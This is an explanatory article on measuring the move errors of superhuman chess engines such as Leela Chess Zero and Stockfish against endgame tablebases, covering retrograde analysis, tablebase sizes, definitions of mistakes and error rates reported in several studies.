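# Measuring the mistakes of superhuman chess engines against endgame tablebases

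## What are endgame tablebases, and why can they grade an engine that no human can?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Engines overtook the best humans around the turn of the century (Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997) and have kept improving. An endgame tablebase is a database that records, for every position with a given small set of pieces, the exact result if both sides play perfectly. Free tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Anyone who lets an engine move in one of those positions can look up whether the move was right, however strong the engine is.

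The rest of chess has no such answer sheet. A grandmaster who disagrees with a modern engine is usually wrong, so grandmasters can't reliably grade it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the same problem for machine learning in general, with chess as one of their test cases. Once a model outperforms people, they write, people are "poor proxies for ground truth". They look instead for contradictions, such as an engine giving opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions. A contradiction proves that at least one evaluation is wrong, but doesn't show which.

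Chess has a well-developed measure of strength, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the formula predicts an average score per game of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. The Stockfish developers, whose program is among the strongest engines, announced version 19 in September 2026 with a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. A 44-point gain predicts a score of about 56% for the new version against the old one. It doesn't show how far either version is from perfect play, because the scale has no known top and every opponent on it can make mistakes too. If both versions misjudge the same kind of position, neither exploits the other's mistake and the rating doesn't change.

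### Why there must be mistakes to find

Chess has no dice and no hidden cards. It follows that every position has a definite result under perfect play, which game theorists call its minimax value. Score a win for the player to move as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Where the game has ended, the rules give the value directly: −1 for a player in checkmate, 0 for a player in stalemate (no legal move, but no check either). Everywhere else the value comes from the positions one move later:

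$$v(s) = \max_m \bigl(-v(s_m)\bigr)$$

Here $s_m$ is the position after move *m*. The opponent moves next, so the value of $s_m$ is from the opponent's point of view, and the minus sign converts it to the mover's. A perfect player picks a move that reaches the maximum.

Nobody has computed this value for the starting position. Haque's master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *On the Road to Perfection* (2021), cites a size of at least 10<sup>123</sup> for the full tree of possible games, assuming 35 legal moves at each turn and 80 plies (single moves by one player). Most experts believe the starting position is a draw.

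The existence of the value is enough to show that engines err, because perfect play by both sides from the same position must always lead to the same result. Martin Müller, who supervised the thesis, explains in a talk, Haque, Husna and colleagues' *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, that either one colour wins every game or every game is a draw. When an engine plays itself, the results vary. In the study behind *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero played 10,000 games of ordinary chess against itself at one second a move. White won about 770, Black won about 410 and the rest were draws. In 1,000 games at one minute a move, White won 18 and Black won 3.

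In any of the games behind those numbers, the losing mistake might have been a chance move, because the researchers had AlphaZero pick the first 20 plies partly at random to keep it from playing the same game over and over. But they also ran 1,000 games from a fixed position, the one after the first moves of the Dutch Defence (1. d4 f5), with AlphaZero always playing the move it rated best. The only randomness left came from the timing of parallel threads in the computer. White won 218, Black won 39 and 743 were draws. If that position is a draw with perfect play, at least 257 of the games contain a mistake, and if it is a win for either side, more of them do.

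So Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) have good reason to infer from varied self-play results, in *On the Road to Perfection*, the conference paper that accompanies the thesis, that even the best AlphaZero-style programs still make mistakes. But these results don't show where in a game a mistake occurred. They also don't give a reliable count, because a drawn game may contain two mistakes that cancel out. Locating and counting mistakes requires the values of the individual positions.

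### Working backwards from checkmate

Searching forward to the end of every possible line is infeasible in most positions, so retrograde analysis works backward from the end of the game. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed it for chess and checkers endings in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis applied it to six small endings. One was king and rook against king, written KRk (capitals for White's pieces, lowercase for Black's).

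A program starts by listing every legal placement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. With no pawns on the board, rotated or mirrored positions are equivalent, so the list only needs positions with Black's king on 10 of the 64 squares.

1. Find every checkmate and mark it as lost for the side to move, at distance 0.
2. Step back one ply. Wherever the side to move has at least one move to a position marked as lost for the opponent, mark the position as won.
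3. Step back another ply. Wherever every legal move leads to a position marked as won for the opponent, mark the position as lost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass marks nothing new.
5. Call everything still unmarked a draw.

For example, suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on c8, Black's king is on a8, and it is Black's move. This is checkmate, so the distance is 0. If the rook is on c1 instead and it is White's move, White wins in one ply by moving the rook to c8.

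In the next position, the rook is still on c1, but Black's king is on b8 and Black is to move. The rook guards c8 and White's king guards a7, b7 and c7, so Black's only move is to a8, where the rook mates. Black loses in two plies. In the last position, the rook is on c2 and White is to move. White has no immediate mate, since a rook on c8 would stand unprotected next to Black's king. But moving the rook to c1 reaches the previous position, so White wins in three plies. The program finds this by comparing each position only with its immediate neighbours, without searching three plies ahead.

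The positions left at the end are draws. In some, Black is stalemated. For example, with White's king on b6 and rook on b7, and Black to move with the king on a8, Black has no legal move but is not in check. In others, Black can take the rook. Haque's thesis reports that 94.4% of the positions in the KRk table are wins for White and 5.6% are draws. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) lists 2,796 drawn positions, which at 5.6% implies roughly 50,000 positions in the whole table.

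The positions left unmarked are certain to be draws. An unmarked position where the game is still going has no move to a position that is lost for the opponent, or step 2 would have marked it as won. It also has at least one move that avoids every position won for the opponent, or step 3 would have marked it as lost. That move leads to another unmarked position, where the same reasoning applies to the other player. Each side can therefore always move to another unmarked position, so neither can force mate.

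Captures and promotions lead from one table to another. A capture in a four-piece ending gives a three-piece ending, and a pawn that reaches the last rank turns KPk into KQk or a similar ending, so builders have to finish those tables first. Once a table is built, a separate program checks its consistency by comparing each position's entry with the entries for the positions one move later.

### Results, distances and the 50-move rule

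The simplest tablebases store only whether each position is a win, draw or loss, which is enough to show that a move has thrown away a win. Most also store a distance. Distance to mate is the number of plies to checkmate when the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible, as in the rook example. Distance to zeroing (DTZ) is the number of plies until the winner can make a favourable capture or pawn move, or give mate.

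The best move can depend on which distance is used. In one position with a queen against a rook, the quickest mate takes two moves, but a table built on distance to the next capture ranks taking the rook first, after which mate takes three. The capture still wins, so it would pass a test of the result but fail one that required the fastest mate.

The "zeroing" in the name refers to resetting the counter used for the 50-move rule. Under this rule, a player may claim a draw after 100 plies in a row (50 moves by each side) without a capture or a pawn move, either of which sets the counter back to zero. Some theoretical wins take far longer than that. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that in the longest seven-piece ending Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture. White wins this position if the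 50-move rule is ignored, but in a tournament Black can claim a draw.

Syzygy, the most widely used family of tablebases today, handles this with five results instead of three. Besides win, draw and loss, it has the "cursed win", where mate can be forced but the 50-move rule lets the defender draw, and the "blessed loss", which is the same result from the defender's side. *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, part of the documentation for the programming library python-chess, states that the stored result assumes a 50-move counter of zero, that the DTZ figure can be off by one ply, and that the tables leave out positions in which castling is still possible.

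The rule has a limited effect on grading engines. In endings with fewer than five pieces, every forced mate takes under 100 plies, so a player who takes the shortest route always mates before the counter runs out. With five or more pieces, some wins depend on the rule, for instance with two bishops against a knight, so the grader has to decide whether to count a cursed win as a win.

### How large the tables are

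Each extra piece multiplies the number of placements by about sixty, because roughly that many squares are free, and adds new combinations of pieces to cover.

| Pieces | Unique legal positions | Size of the Syzygy tables | Year of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 25.8 KB | 2013 |
| 4 | 125,246,598 | 4.3 MB | 2013 |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 979.6 MB | 2013 |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 160.2 GB | 2013 |
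| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 18.4 TB | 2018 |

Three families of tables come up repeatedly, Gaviota, Syzygy and Lomonosov. Gaviota covers up to five pieces and stores distance to mate, in about 7 GB. Syzygy covers up to seven pieces and stores results and DTZ. The Lomonosov tables store distance to mate for seven pieces. A team at Moscow State University computed them in 2012 on the supercomputer that gave them their name. They take up 140 TB by one count and 100 TB by revoof's, and they have been offline since a ransomware attack in 2021.

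Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece Syzygy tables over five months in 2018 using a program by Ronald de Man, partly on a machine with 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The tables take up 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits per position, and are so compact partly because they use DTZ. They were the first complete seven-piece set, since the earlier Lomonosov tables omitted endings with six pieces against a lone king, where the result is rarely in doubt. No complete set yet covers more than seven pieces, although partial eight-piece tables now exist.

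### Two engines that work differently

A tablebase can grade a move regardless of how the engine found it. This is useful because the two most thoroughly tested engines, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, find their moves in quite different ways.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It trains a large neural network on the outcomes of games it plays against itself, using computing time donated by volunteers. The version in Haque's thesis, from May 2021, had 30 blocks of layers with 384 filters each. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, called the policy, and an estimate of the game's result, called the value.

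The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which is a series of simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows a line of moves, favouring those with a high policy or good values so far and giving some weight to moves it has rarely tried. When the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into every position along the line. Once the simulations run out, the engine plays the move it visited most. Unlike the older programs that gave the method its name, this search does not use random playouts to the end of the game.

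Stockfish relies on a much smaller network, called NNUE, which Sadmine and colleagues describe as having just four layers, designed for speed on an ordinary processor. A typical chess move changes only part of the network's input, so the program recomputes only part of the network. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which computes the minimax value to a given depth while skipping lines that can't affect it. For example, if one move guarantees at least a draw and the first reply examined to a second move wins for the opponent, the program can drop the second move without examining the other replies. In the best case, this cuts the work from $b^d$ positions to about $b^{d/2}$, for *b* legal moves per position and a depth of *d* plies. With 35 moves and 10 plies, the number of positions falls from about 3 quadrillion to about 50 million.

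Alpha-beta skipping never changes the answer at the chosen depth. Stockfish searches deeper by also cutting off or shortening lines that merely look bad, and this can change the answer.

In DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go*, AlphaZero examines about 60 thousand positions a second, while the 2018 version of Stockfish, which did not yet have a neural network, examines about 60 million. AlphaZero reaches fewer positions because it spends more time estimating each one carefully. Unless the search runs all the way to the end of the game, both engines choose moves using estimates that can be wrong.

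Engines can look up endgame positions in tablebases instead of estimating them. Stockfish does this once the user sets SyzygyPath to the location of the files. According to Stockfish's documentation, if the position on the board is in the tables, the engine first finds all the moves that preserve the win or draw under the 50-move rule, then searches only those. If the board still has too many pieces, the engine looks up positions it reaches deeper in its search. An engine in this mode would score close to perfectly on any tablebase test, because it would be using the same kind of data used to grade it. A test of what the network and search can do on their own has to run with the tables switched off.

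## How is an engine's mistake counted against a tablebase?

A mistake is a move that worsens the exact result, from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss. If *v* is the exact value of a position for the player to move, as before, then a move *m* in position *s* is a mistake when

$$-v(s_m) < v(s)$$

Haque and colleagues applied this definition to Leela in 2021, and Sadmine and colleagues to both Leela and Stockfish in 2023. Any winning move counts as correct, even if it isn't the fastest. Turning a win into a loss counts as one mistake, the same as turning it into a draw.

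For each ending, such as KQkq (king and queen against king and queen), Haque and colleagues took these steps:

1. List every legal position with those pieces, keeping only one from each group of mirror images.
2. Look up the exact result of the position and of every legal move in it.
3. Discard the position if all its moves lead to the same result.
4. Give the engine each remaining position and let it choose one move.
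5. Count the moves that worsen the result, and divide by the number of positions tested.

The listing method comes from Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*, an online count of endgame positions. It treats positions as the same if they differ only by mirroring, rotation or a swap of colours. Without pawns, a position can have up to 16 equivalent versions. Pawns move in only one direction, so a position with pawns has at most four.

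"Legal" here means only that each side has exactly one king, no pawn stands on the first or last rank, and the player to move cannot capture the enemy king. A position can count as legal even if no real game could reach it. Sadmine and colleagues also ruled out castling and en passant (a special pawn capture). This reduces coverage very little, since by Kryukov's count only 0.09% of four-piece positions include a right to castle and 0.02% a right to capture en passant.

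Running the engine takes most of the computing time. Haque and colleagues needed about 3 hours of processor time to list the KQkq positions and 36 hours to look them up, but 30 days to run Leela on about two million of them at four search settings. They ran the search on a single thread to avoid the randomness that parallel threads cause. They also switched off "smart pruning", a feature that stops the search from running simulations on unpromising moves. Switching it off makes the program more like the original AlphaZero, but less like Leela as people normally run it.

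### Which positions to leave out

In a lost position, every legal move loses, so no move can be a mistake. The same is true of a position where every move wins or every move draws. Including such positions in the test lowers the error rate without changing the number of mistakes.

The size of this effect shows up in the five-piece ending KQRkq, where Haque and colleagues tested a random 1% sample. The sample held 1,214,165 legal positions, of which 830,716 offered a choice between different results. Leela's strong network of May 2021, choosing moves by policy alone, went wrong in 1.857% of those 830,716. Spread over all the legal positions in the sample, the same mistakes would give a rate of 1.27%. (Sampling matters much less. With this many positions, it leaves an uncertainty of about 0.03 percentage points either way.)

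Sadmine and colleagues also skipped lost positions, as "of no use" for finding mistakes, but they kept some others in which no mistake is possible. Their test includes 53,806 positions with king and knight against king, exactly Kryukov's total for that ending, and 52,234 with king and bishop against king. Neither side can ever give checkmate in these two endings, which make up 70% of the three-piece positions. The 2023 version of Leela without search has a three-piece error rate of 0.13% if they are included and 0.43% if they are excluded. The two endings barely affect the overall figures, though, because they are a small part of a set of millions.

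Dropping lost positions hides one kind of bad play. A defender in a theoretically lost position can still choose between a move that holds out for 40 plies and one that allows mate in two. The move that holds out longer is better against an opponent who sometimes errs. Haque and colleagues list this as future work.

### Decision depth

Some mistakes take much longer to punish than others. To sort positions by this, Haque and colleagues defined the decision depth. In a won position, it is the distance to mate. In a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after any losing move.

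Their example of a drawn position comes from KQkq. White has a king on h6 and a queen on a7, Black has a king on a1 and a queen on b5, and Black is in check. Black has five legal moves. Moving the king to b1 or b2 draws. Blocking the check with the queen, on a4, a5 or a6, loses, because White takes the queen. The distances to mate after these three moves are 15, 15 and 17 plies, so

$$\text{decision depth} = \max(15, 15, 17) = 17$$

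Decision depth measures how far ahead a player would have to look to see every losing move end in checkmate, not how hard the position is for a player with any chess knowledge. A beginner can see that blocking the check loses the queen, and can reject the move without working out the following 17 plies. An engine can do the same if its value estimate scores a queen against a bare king as a win.

### Grading people, and the random mover as a baseline

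Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, graded human moves with the same definition of a mistake. They took every position with up to six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Removing lost positions left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 grandmaster decisions. The amateurs mostly had three minutes each for the whole game.

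Besides the player's rating and the time left on the clock, they wanted a measure of how dangerous each position was. They used the share of legal moves that are mistakes, which they call the blunder potential:

$$\beta(P) = \frac{b(P)}{n(P)}$$

Here *n* is the number of legal moves in position *P* and *b* is the number of mistakes among them. In the queen ending above, three of Black's five moves lose, so the blunder potential is 0.6.

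This is also the chance that a player who picks a legal move at random will go wrong. The error rate of a random mover over a whole set of positions *S* is therefore the average blunder potential:

$$\text{random error rate} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{P \in S} \beta(P)$$

An engine's error rate should be reported with the baseline, the error rate of a player who moves at random. An engine that errs in 2% of positions is playing well if a random mover would err in 60% of them, but barely better than random if a random mover would err in 3%. In king and knight against king, the baseline is zero, so no engine can err. Neither Haque and colleagues nor Sadmine and colleagues report the baseline for the endings they tested. An engine may err more often in one ending than in another partly because more of the available moves are mistakes.

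To describe how people compare with a random mover, Anderson and colleagues tried a simple model. Suppose a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given mistake. The chance of a mistake is then

$$\frac{b}{c(n-b)+b} = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

They found the best fit at *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the grandmasters. Putting those values into the formula gives these error rates, which are approximations to the observed curves:

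| Blunder potential | Random mover | Amateurs (*c* = 15) | Grandmasters (*c* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did, even though a 600-point advantage predicts a score of about 97%. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

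Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual mistakes in a set of decisions, half of which were mistakes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy. The two players' ratings gave 55% and the time remaining gave 53%, and neither improved the prediction once the model included the difficulty measures. But when the researchers compared players in the same position, for 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 mistakes, rating alone gave 62%. Differences in skill are easier to see when the position is fixed, which is a good reason to test two engines on identical positions, as Sadmine and colleagues did.

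Engines may not find the same positions difficult as people do. Even among people, Anderson and colleagues found a few common positions where stronger players erred more often than weaker ones.

### Correct moves that make no progress

Any move that keeps the win counts as correct, so a program can play every move correctly and still never win. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) describes an extreme case, a network for king and queen against king that is far from superhuman. A language model wrote all the network's weights without training it on any data.

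Garrido Merchán checked the network in all 144,508 legal positions where it was to move. It never gave an avoidable stalemate or left its queen to be taken for nothing, the only ways to throw away the win in this ending, so it made no mistakes by the tablebase definition. It also gave mate in all 2,448 positions where it could mate in one move.

The network then played 3,000 full games against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network. The longest forced mate in this ending takes ten moves, and the network had 30. It gave checkmate in only 9.13% of the games and ran out of moves in the rest, because its move brought mate closer in only 39% of positions. In the others, it kept the win but left mate just as far away or further.

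Much stronger programs can have a milder form of this problem. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. It chose moves without search and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans. Their training data gave every forced mate a 100% winning chance, whether it took three moves or thirty, so in clearly won positions the program sometimes switched between winning plans. To address this, they let Stockfish choose the move when the program's top five moves all looked almost certain to win. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same weakness in SOLIS, a later chess program that sometimes drew or lost games it should have won.

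It is less clear how far this applies to Leela, because its network has an extra output, which the programs above lack, that estimates how many plies remain in the game. Haque and colleagues leave open how often Leela keeps a win but increases the distance to mate, and how often this would lead to a draw under the 50-move rule. One could find out from the same data by counting the moves that shorten the distance to mate, as Garrido Merchán did.

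A one-move test also can't measure how mistakes add up. Suppose an engine errs in 0.1% of positions and has to make 50 decisions in an ending. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%. Whether a mistake matters depends on whether the opponent finds the moves that punish it. Anderson and colleagues point out that, similarly, one drawing move may set the opponent difficult problems and another none, yet both count as equally correct.

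### Why not use centipawn loss?

A popular measure of bad moves in chess is the average centipawn loss. A centipawn, the unit engines use for their evaluations, is a hundredth of a pawn. If an engine scores the best move at +150 and a player chooses a move it scores at +30, the loss is 120 centipawns. The measure's advantage is that it works in positions with any number of pieces.

But it measures a change in an engine's opinion, and the result may stay the same. Ruoss and colleagues convert centipawns into winning chances with a formula from Lichess:

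$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\times\,\text{centipawns}}}$$

By this formula, a drop from +1000 to +500 lowers the winning chance from about 98% to 86%. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) defines a blunder as a move that lowers the winning chance by at least 10 percentage points, so this drop would qualify. But both positions may be simple wins, in which case the tablebase count is zero. A drop from +30 to 0 lowers the winning chance by less than 3 points, even if the first position is a win with perfect play and the second is a draw.

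Sadmine and colleagues calculated centipawn losses for four-piece positions in which one engine erred and the other didn't. Where Leela erred, the average was −408 with a standard deviation of 1,739. Where Stockfish erred, it was 282 with a standard deviation of 1,476. They conclude that Leela evaluates its mistaken positions more accurately. The two averages are weak evidence for this because the standard deviations are so large, especially since the figures come from engines whose judgement is being tested.

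### Listed positions and positions from games

Some positions come up in games much more often than others, but a list of all legal positions counts each one equally. For their prediction test, Anderson and colleagues used the 320,000 positions that came up most often in the amateur games. These positions accounted for 6.6 million decisions, more than a quarter of the amateur data, but by Kryukov's count they make up only about one in 12 million of all positions with up to six pieces.

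The mix of positions tested can change an engine's error rate even if its play in each position stays the same. In the KQRkq sample, Leela's network without search made mistakes in 1.137% of the won positions and 5.186% of the drawn ones. Since 82% of the tested positions were wins, the overall rate was 1.857%. If won and drawn positions were equally common and each group kept its own error rate, the overall rate would be 3.16%.

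It is also unclear whether testing an engine on the full list of positions overstates or understates how often it errs in practice. The list contains many positions where a player can simply take a queen, which should be easy, and many strange arrangements that neither player would have allowed. An error rate over the full list is a fair measure of how well an engine has mastered an ending, but estimating how often it errs in practice requires sampling positions from its games.

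Listed positions also come without the moves that led to them, but this doesn't make the tablebase's answer wrong. The repetition rule lets a player claim a draw when a position comes up three times. However, *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position, so the exact result is the same with or without the rule.

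The missing moves may affect how well Leela plays. Its network takes a sequence of recent board positions as input, which it always has in a game, except at the very start. In the tablebase test, it gets a single position without the earlier ones. Neither Haque and colleagues nor Sadmine and colleagues measured how many of Leela's mistakes would disappear if each position came with a plausible history.

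## How often does Leela Chess Zero go wrong?

In the endings researchers have checked, Leela rarely makes mistakes when it chooses moves by policy alone, and it makes even fewer when it searches. The most detailed counts come from Haque and colleagues, who tested version 0.27 in 2021. Without search, a strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of four-piece positions, or about one in 430. With a search of 1,600 simulations, it made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions. In a difficult five-piece ending, it made about one mistake per 3,600 positions with the same search.

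These rates describe a small selection of endings. Haque and colleagues left out the endings where a lone king faces a king and bishop or a king and knight, which are always draws. They kept six of the fifteen four-piece endings with two pieces on each side, and all six have a good number of winning positions for both sides. They left out rook against knight, for example, because the side with the knight has no winning positions. They also skipped every ending with three pieces against a lone king. The error rate over all four-piece positions could be higher or lower than the rate for these six.

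Both networks in the test came from a training run called T60, which had produced more than 10,000 snapshots by October 2021. The strong network, rated 3062, was the best-performing snapshot up to 2 May 2021. The weak one, rated 1717, was taken 60 updates after the run started from random play. These ratings come from games between versions of Leela, so they aren't comparable with human ratings.

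Each network played every position four times, once by policy alone and once each with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Leela uses 800 simulations a move when it generates training games. Haque and colleagues kept the numbers this low because they had limited computing power. They ran the search on one thread with smart pruning off.

### The counts

The table shows the number of mistakes for each network and search budget.

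| Ending | Positions tested | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 | Weak, 800 | Weak, 1,600 | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 800 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KQk | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KRk | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 8,999 | 4,429 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
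| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 2,562 | 1,547 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 1,717 | 644 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 28,678 | 19,066 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 27,395 | 18,756 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 46,308 | 35,549 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |

With three pieces on the board, the strong network made five mistakes without search. All five were missed wins with king and pawn against king, and 400 simulations were enough to correct them.

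The strong network's error rate varies widely across four-piece endings. Without search, it was 0.010% with a rook on each side (KRkr) and 0.441% with a pawn on each side (KPkp), about 43 times as high. The three endings with pawns account for 85% of the network's four-piece mistakes without search and 82 of the 89 that remain at 1,600 simulations.

There is no random-mover baseline, but the weak network's error rates give a rough idea of how easy it was to go wrong in each ending. Without search, they range from 7.3% to 11.7% across the six endings, and KRkr, at 7.3%, is only a little below the others. There were evidently many ways to go wrong in KRkr, and training removed nearly all of the mistakes.

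### Training and search

The rates below are pooled over the positions of all six four-piece endings, except in the last column, which is for KQRkq (king, queen and rook against king and queen). Haque and colleagues tested only the strong network on KQRkq.

| Simulations | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, KQRkq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.99% | 0.2306% | 1.857% |
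| 400 | 0.83% | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Without search, the weak network made 43 times as many four-piece mistakes as the strong one. Haque and colleagues gave the improvement as 20 to 80 times in a later talk. That range fits five of the six endings, but in KRkr the number of mistakes fell about 700-fold.

This difference may be partly due to the networks' designs rather than training alone. The strong network has 30 blocks of 384 filters and the weak one has 24 blocks of 320. The number of weights grows roughly with the number of blocks times the square of the number of filters, so the strong network has about 1.8 times as many. Unlike the weak one, it also estimates the plies left in the game and gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing an early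 and a late snapshot of the same design.

The effect of search is easier to isolate, because the network stays the same while the search budget changes. Going from no search to 1,600 simulations cut the weak network's mistakes 26-fold and the strong network's about 535-fold. Even with 1,600 simulations, the weak network had a higher overall mistake rate than the strong network with no search (0.39% against 0.23%). It did better in only two of the six endings, KQkr and KPkp.

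Each doubling of the budget, from 400 to 800 and from 800 to 1,600, removed about 65% of the strong network's remaining mistakes but only about 30% of the weak network's. So search and training together reduced mistakes more than one would expect from their separate effects. Haque and colleagues attribute this to the strong network's better policy, which steers the search towards better moves. But the strong network presumably also has a better value estimate, which the search uses to judge the positions it reaches. The counts can't show how much each contributed, but running the search with one network's policy and the other's value estimate could.

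If each further doubling of the simulations kept removing 65% of the remaining mistakes, the last of the 89 would disappear at roughly 30,000 simulations. This is only an extrapolation, and the figure may be too low for harder endings. In one KQRkq position that Haque and colleagues followed further, Leela settled on a winning move only after 80,187 simulations.

A larger budget lowered the total number of mistakes in every ending where mistakes remained, but it didn't help in every group of positions. The published rates for KQkq imply that the strong network's mistakes in won positions fell from 30 to 15 to 0 as the budget rose from 400 to 1,600. Its mistakes in drawn positions rose from 6 to 9, then fell back to 6.

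### Are wins or draws harder?

Haque and colleagues conclude that in most of these endings Leela errs more often in won positions than in drawn ones. The rates for the strong network give this only partial support:

| Ending | Wins, no search | Draws, no search | Wins, 400 simulations | Draws, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 0.296% | 0.027% | 0.0032% | 0.0005% |
| KQkr | 0.153% | 2.01% | 0.0014% | 0.029% |
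| KRkr | 0.023% | 0.004% | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 0.439% | 0.445% | 0.0102% | 0.0062% |
| KPkq | 0.118% | 0.294% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| KQRkq | 1.137% | 5.186% | 0.040% | 0.297% |

The table above omits KPkr because its published error rates contradict the published counts. In their conference paper, Haque and colleagues report an error rate of 0.411% for won KPkr positions at 400 simulations, which would mean thousands of mistakes, but they count only 196 for wins and draws together. Their table also mixes units. The KPkq entries are labelled as percentages but match the counts only if they are fractions, so they are multiplied by 100 in the table above. The thesis has the same errors in logarithmic form.

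The results don't show a general rule about whether won or drawn positions are harder. With KPkq corrected, the strong network without search did clearly worse in won positions than in drawn ones in only two of the five four-piece endings, KQkq and KRkr. It did worse in drawn positions in KQkr and KPkq, and about equally well in both in KPkp. At 400 simulations, won positions were harder in KPkp too.

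In the five-piece ending, Leela erred much more often in drawn positions than in won ones. Draws made up 18% of the tested positions but accounted for about half of the mistakes without search and about two thirds at 1,600 simulations. Search reduced the error rate about 100-fold in won positions and 50-fold in drawn ones. Part of the gap may exist because a larger share of the legal moves in drawn positions are mistakes.

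### A later test with higher error rates

Sadmine and colleagues tested a newer version of Leela, 0.29.0, in 2023. Their main results are for the policy alone, and Leela did worse than in the 2021 study in every ending that both covered.

| Ending | 2021, strong network | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| KQk | 0 | 0.82% |
| KRk | 0 | 0.09% |
| KQkq | 0.15% | 0.96% |
| KQkr | 0.25% | 0.99% |
| KRkr | 0.01% | 0.34% |
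| KPkp | 0.44% | 1.66% |

The studies' different sets of positions don't explain the gap in the endings where the sets are easiest to compare. In KRkr, both sets included about 785,000 won positions. At the 2021 rates, there would be about 180 mistakes in them, but Sadmine and colleagues counted 1,839 in 2023. In KQkq, both had about 935,000 won positions, with roughly 2,800 mistakes in 2021 and 14,682 in 2023. The 2023 sets also kept positions in which no mistake is possible, which should have lowered the mistake rates.

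A weaker network is a more likely explanation. Sadmine and colleagues wanted two engines of similar strength, so they set both to 2850, the highest rating they could set for Stockfish. They don't name Leela's network, and the version number identifies only the program, which can run a strong network or a weak one. The 2023 rates are therefore poor evidence that Leela was getting worse, and they shouldn't be read as the error rates of the best Leela available that year.

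They also tried a search of up to 400 positions on four sets where the two engines had differed most. As in 2021, the search greatly reduced Leela's mistakes.

### From four pieces to five

In the 2021 test, the strong network's error rate without search was eight times as high in KQRkq as in the four-piece endings. With search, the ratio rose to about 25 at 400 simulations and 64 at 1,600, because each doubling of the number of simulations removed only 40 to 46% of the KQRkq mistakes. Haque and colleagues conclude that Leela plays worse as the number of pieces increases.

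That may well be true, but this comparison can't show how much of the rise is due to the fifth piece. KQRkq was the only five-piece ending in the test, and Haque and colleagues picked it partly because it contains positions that are difficult for people. Its longest forced mate takes 131 plies. Error rates also varied 43-fold among endings with the same number of pieces, far more than the eightfold difference between the four-piece average and KQRkq.

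A bigger sample of KQRkq wouldn't settle this, because the 830,716 positions tested already narrow the rate at 1,600 simulations to between about 0.024% and 0.031% for the whole ending.

The 2023 test is more informative on this point because it included six five-piece endings, each with two white pieces besides the king against a single black pawn. Pooling the counts of Sadmine and colleagues gives Leela an error rate of 1.70% in these endings, about double the 0.88% in their seven four-piece endings. The 2021 figures suggested an eightfold rise. The error rates of individual five-piece and four-piece endings also overlap. Leela erred in 0.99% of positions with queen and knight against pawn (five pieces) and in 1.69% with rook against pawn (four pieces). The highest rate was 3.41%, for bishop and knight against pawn.

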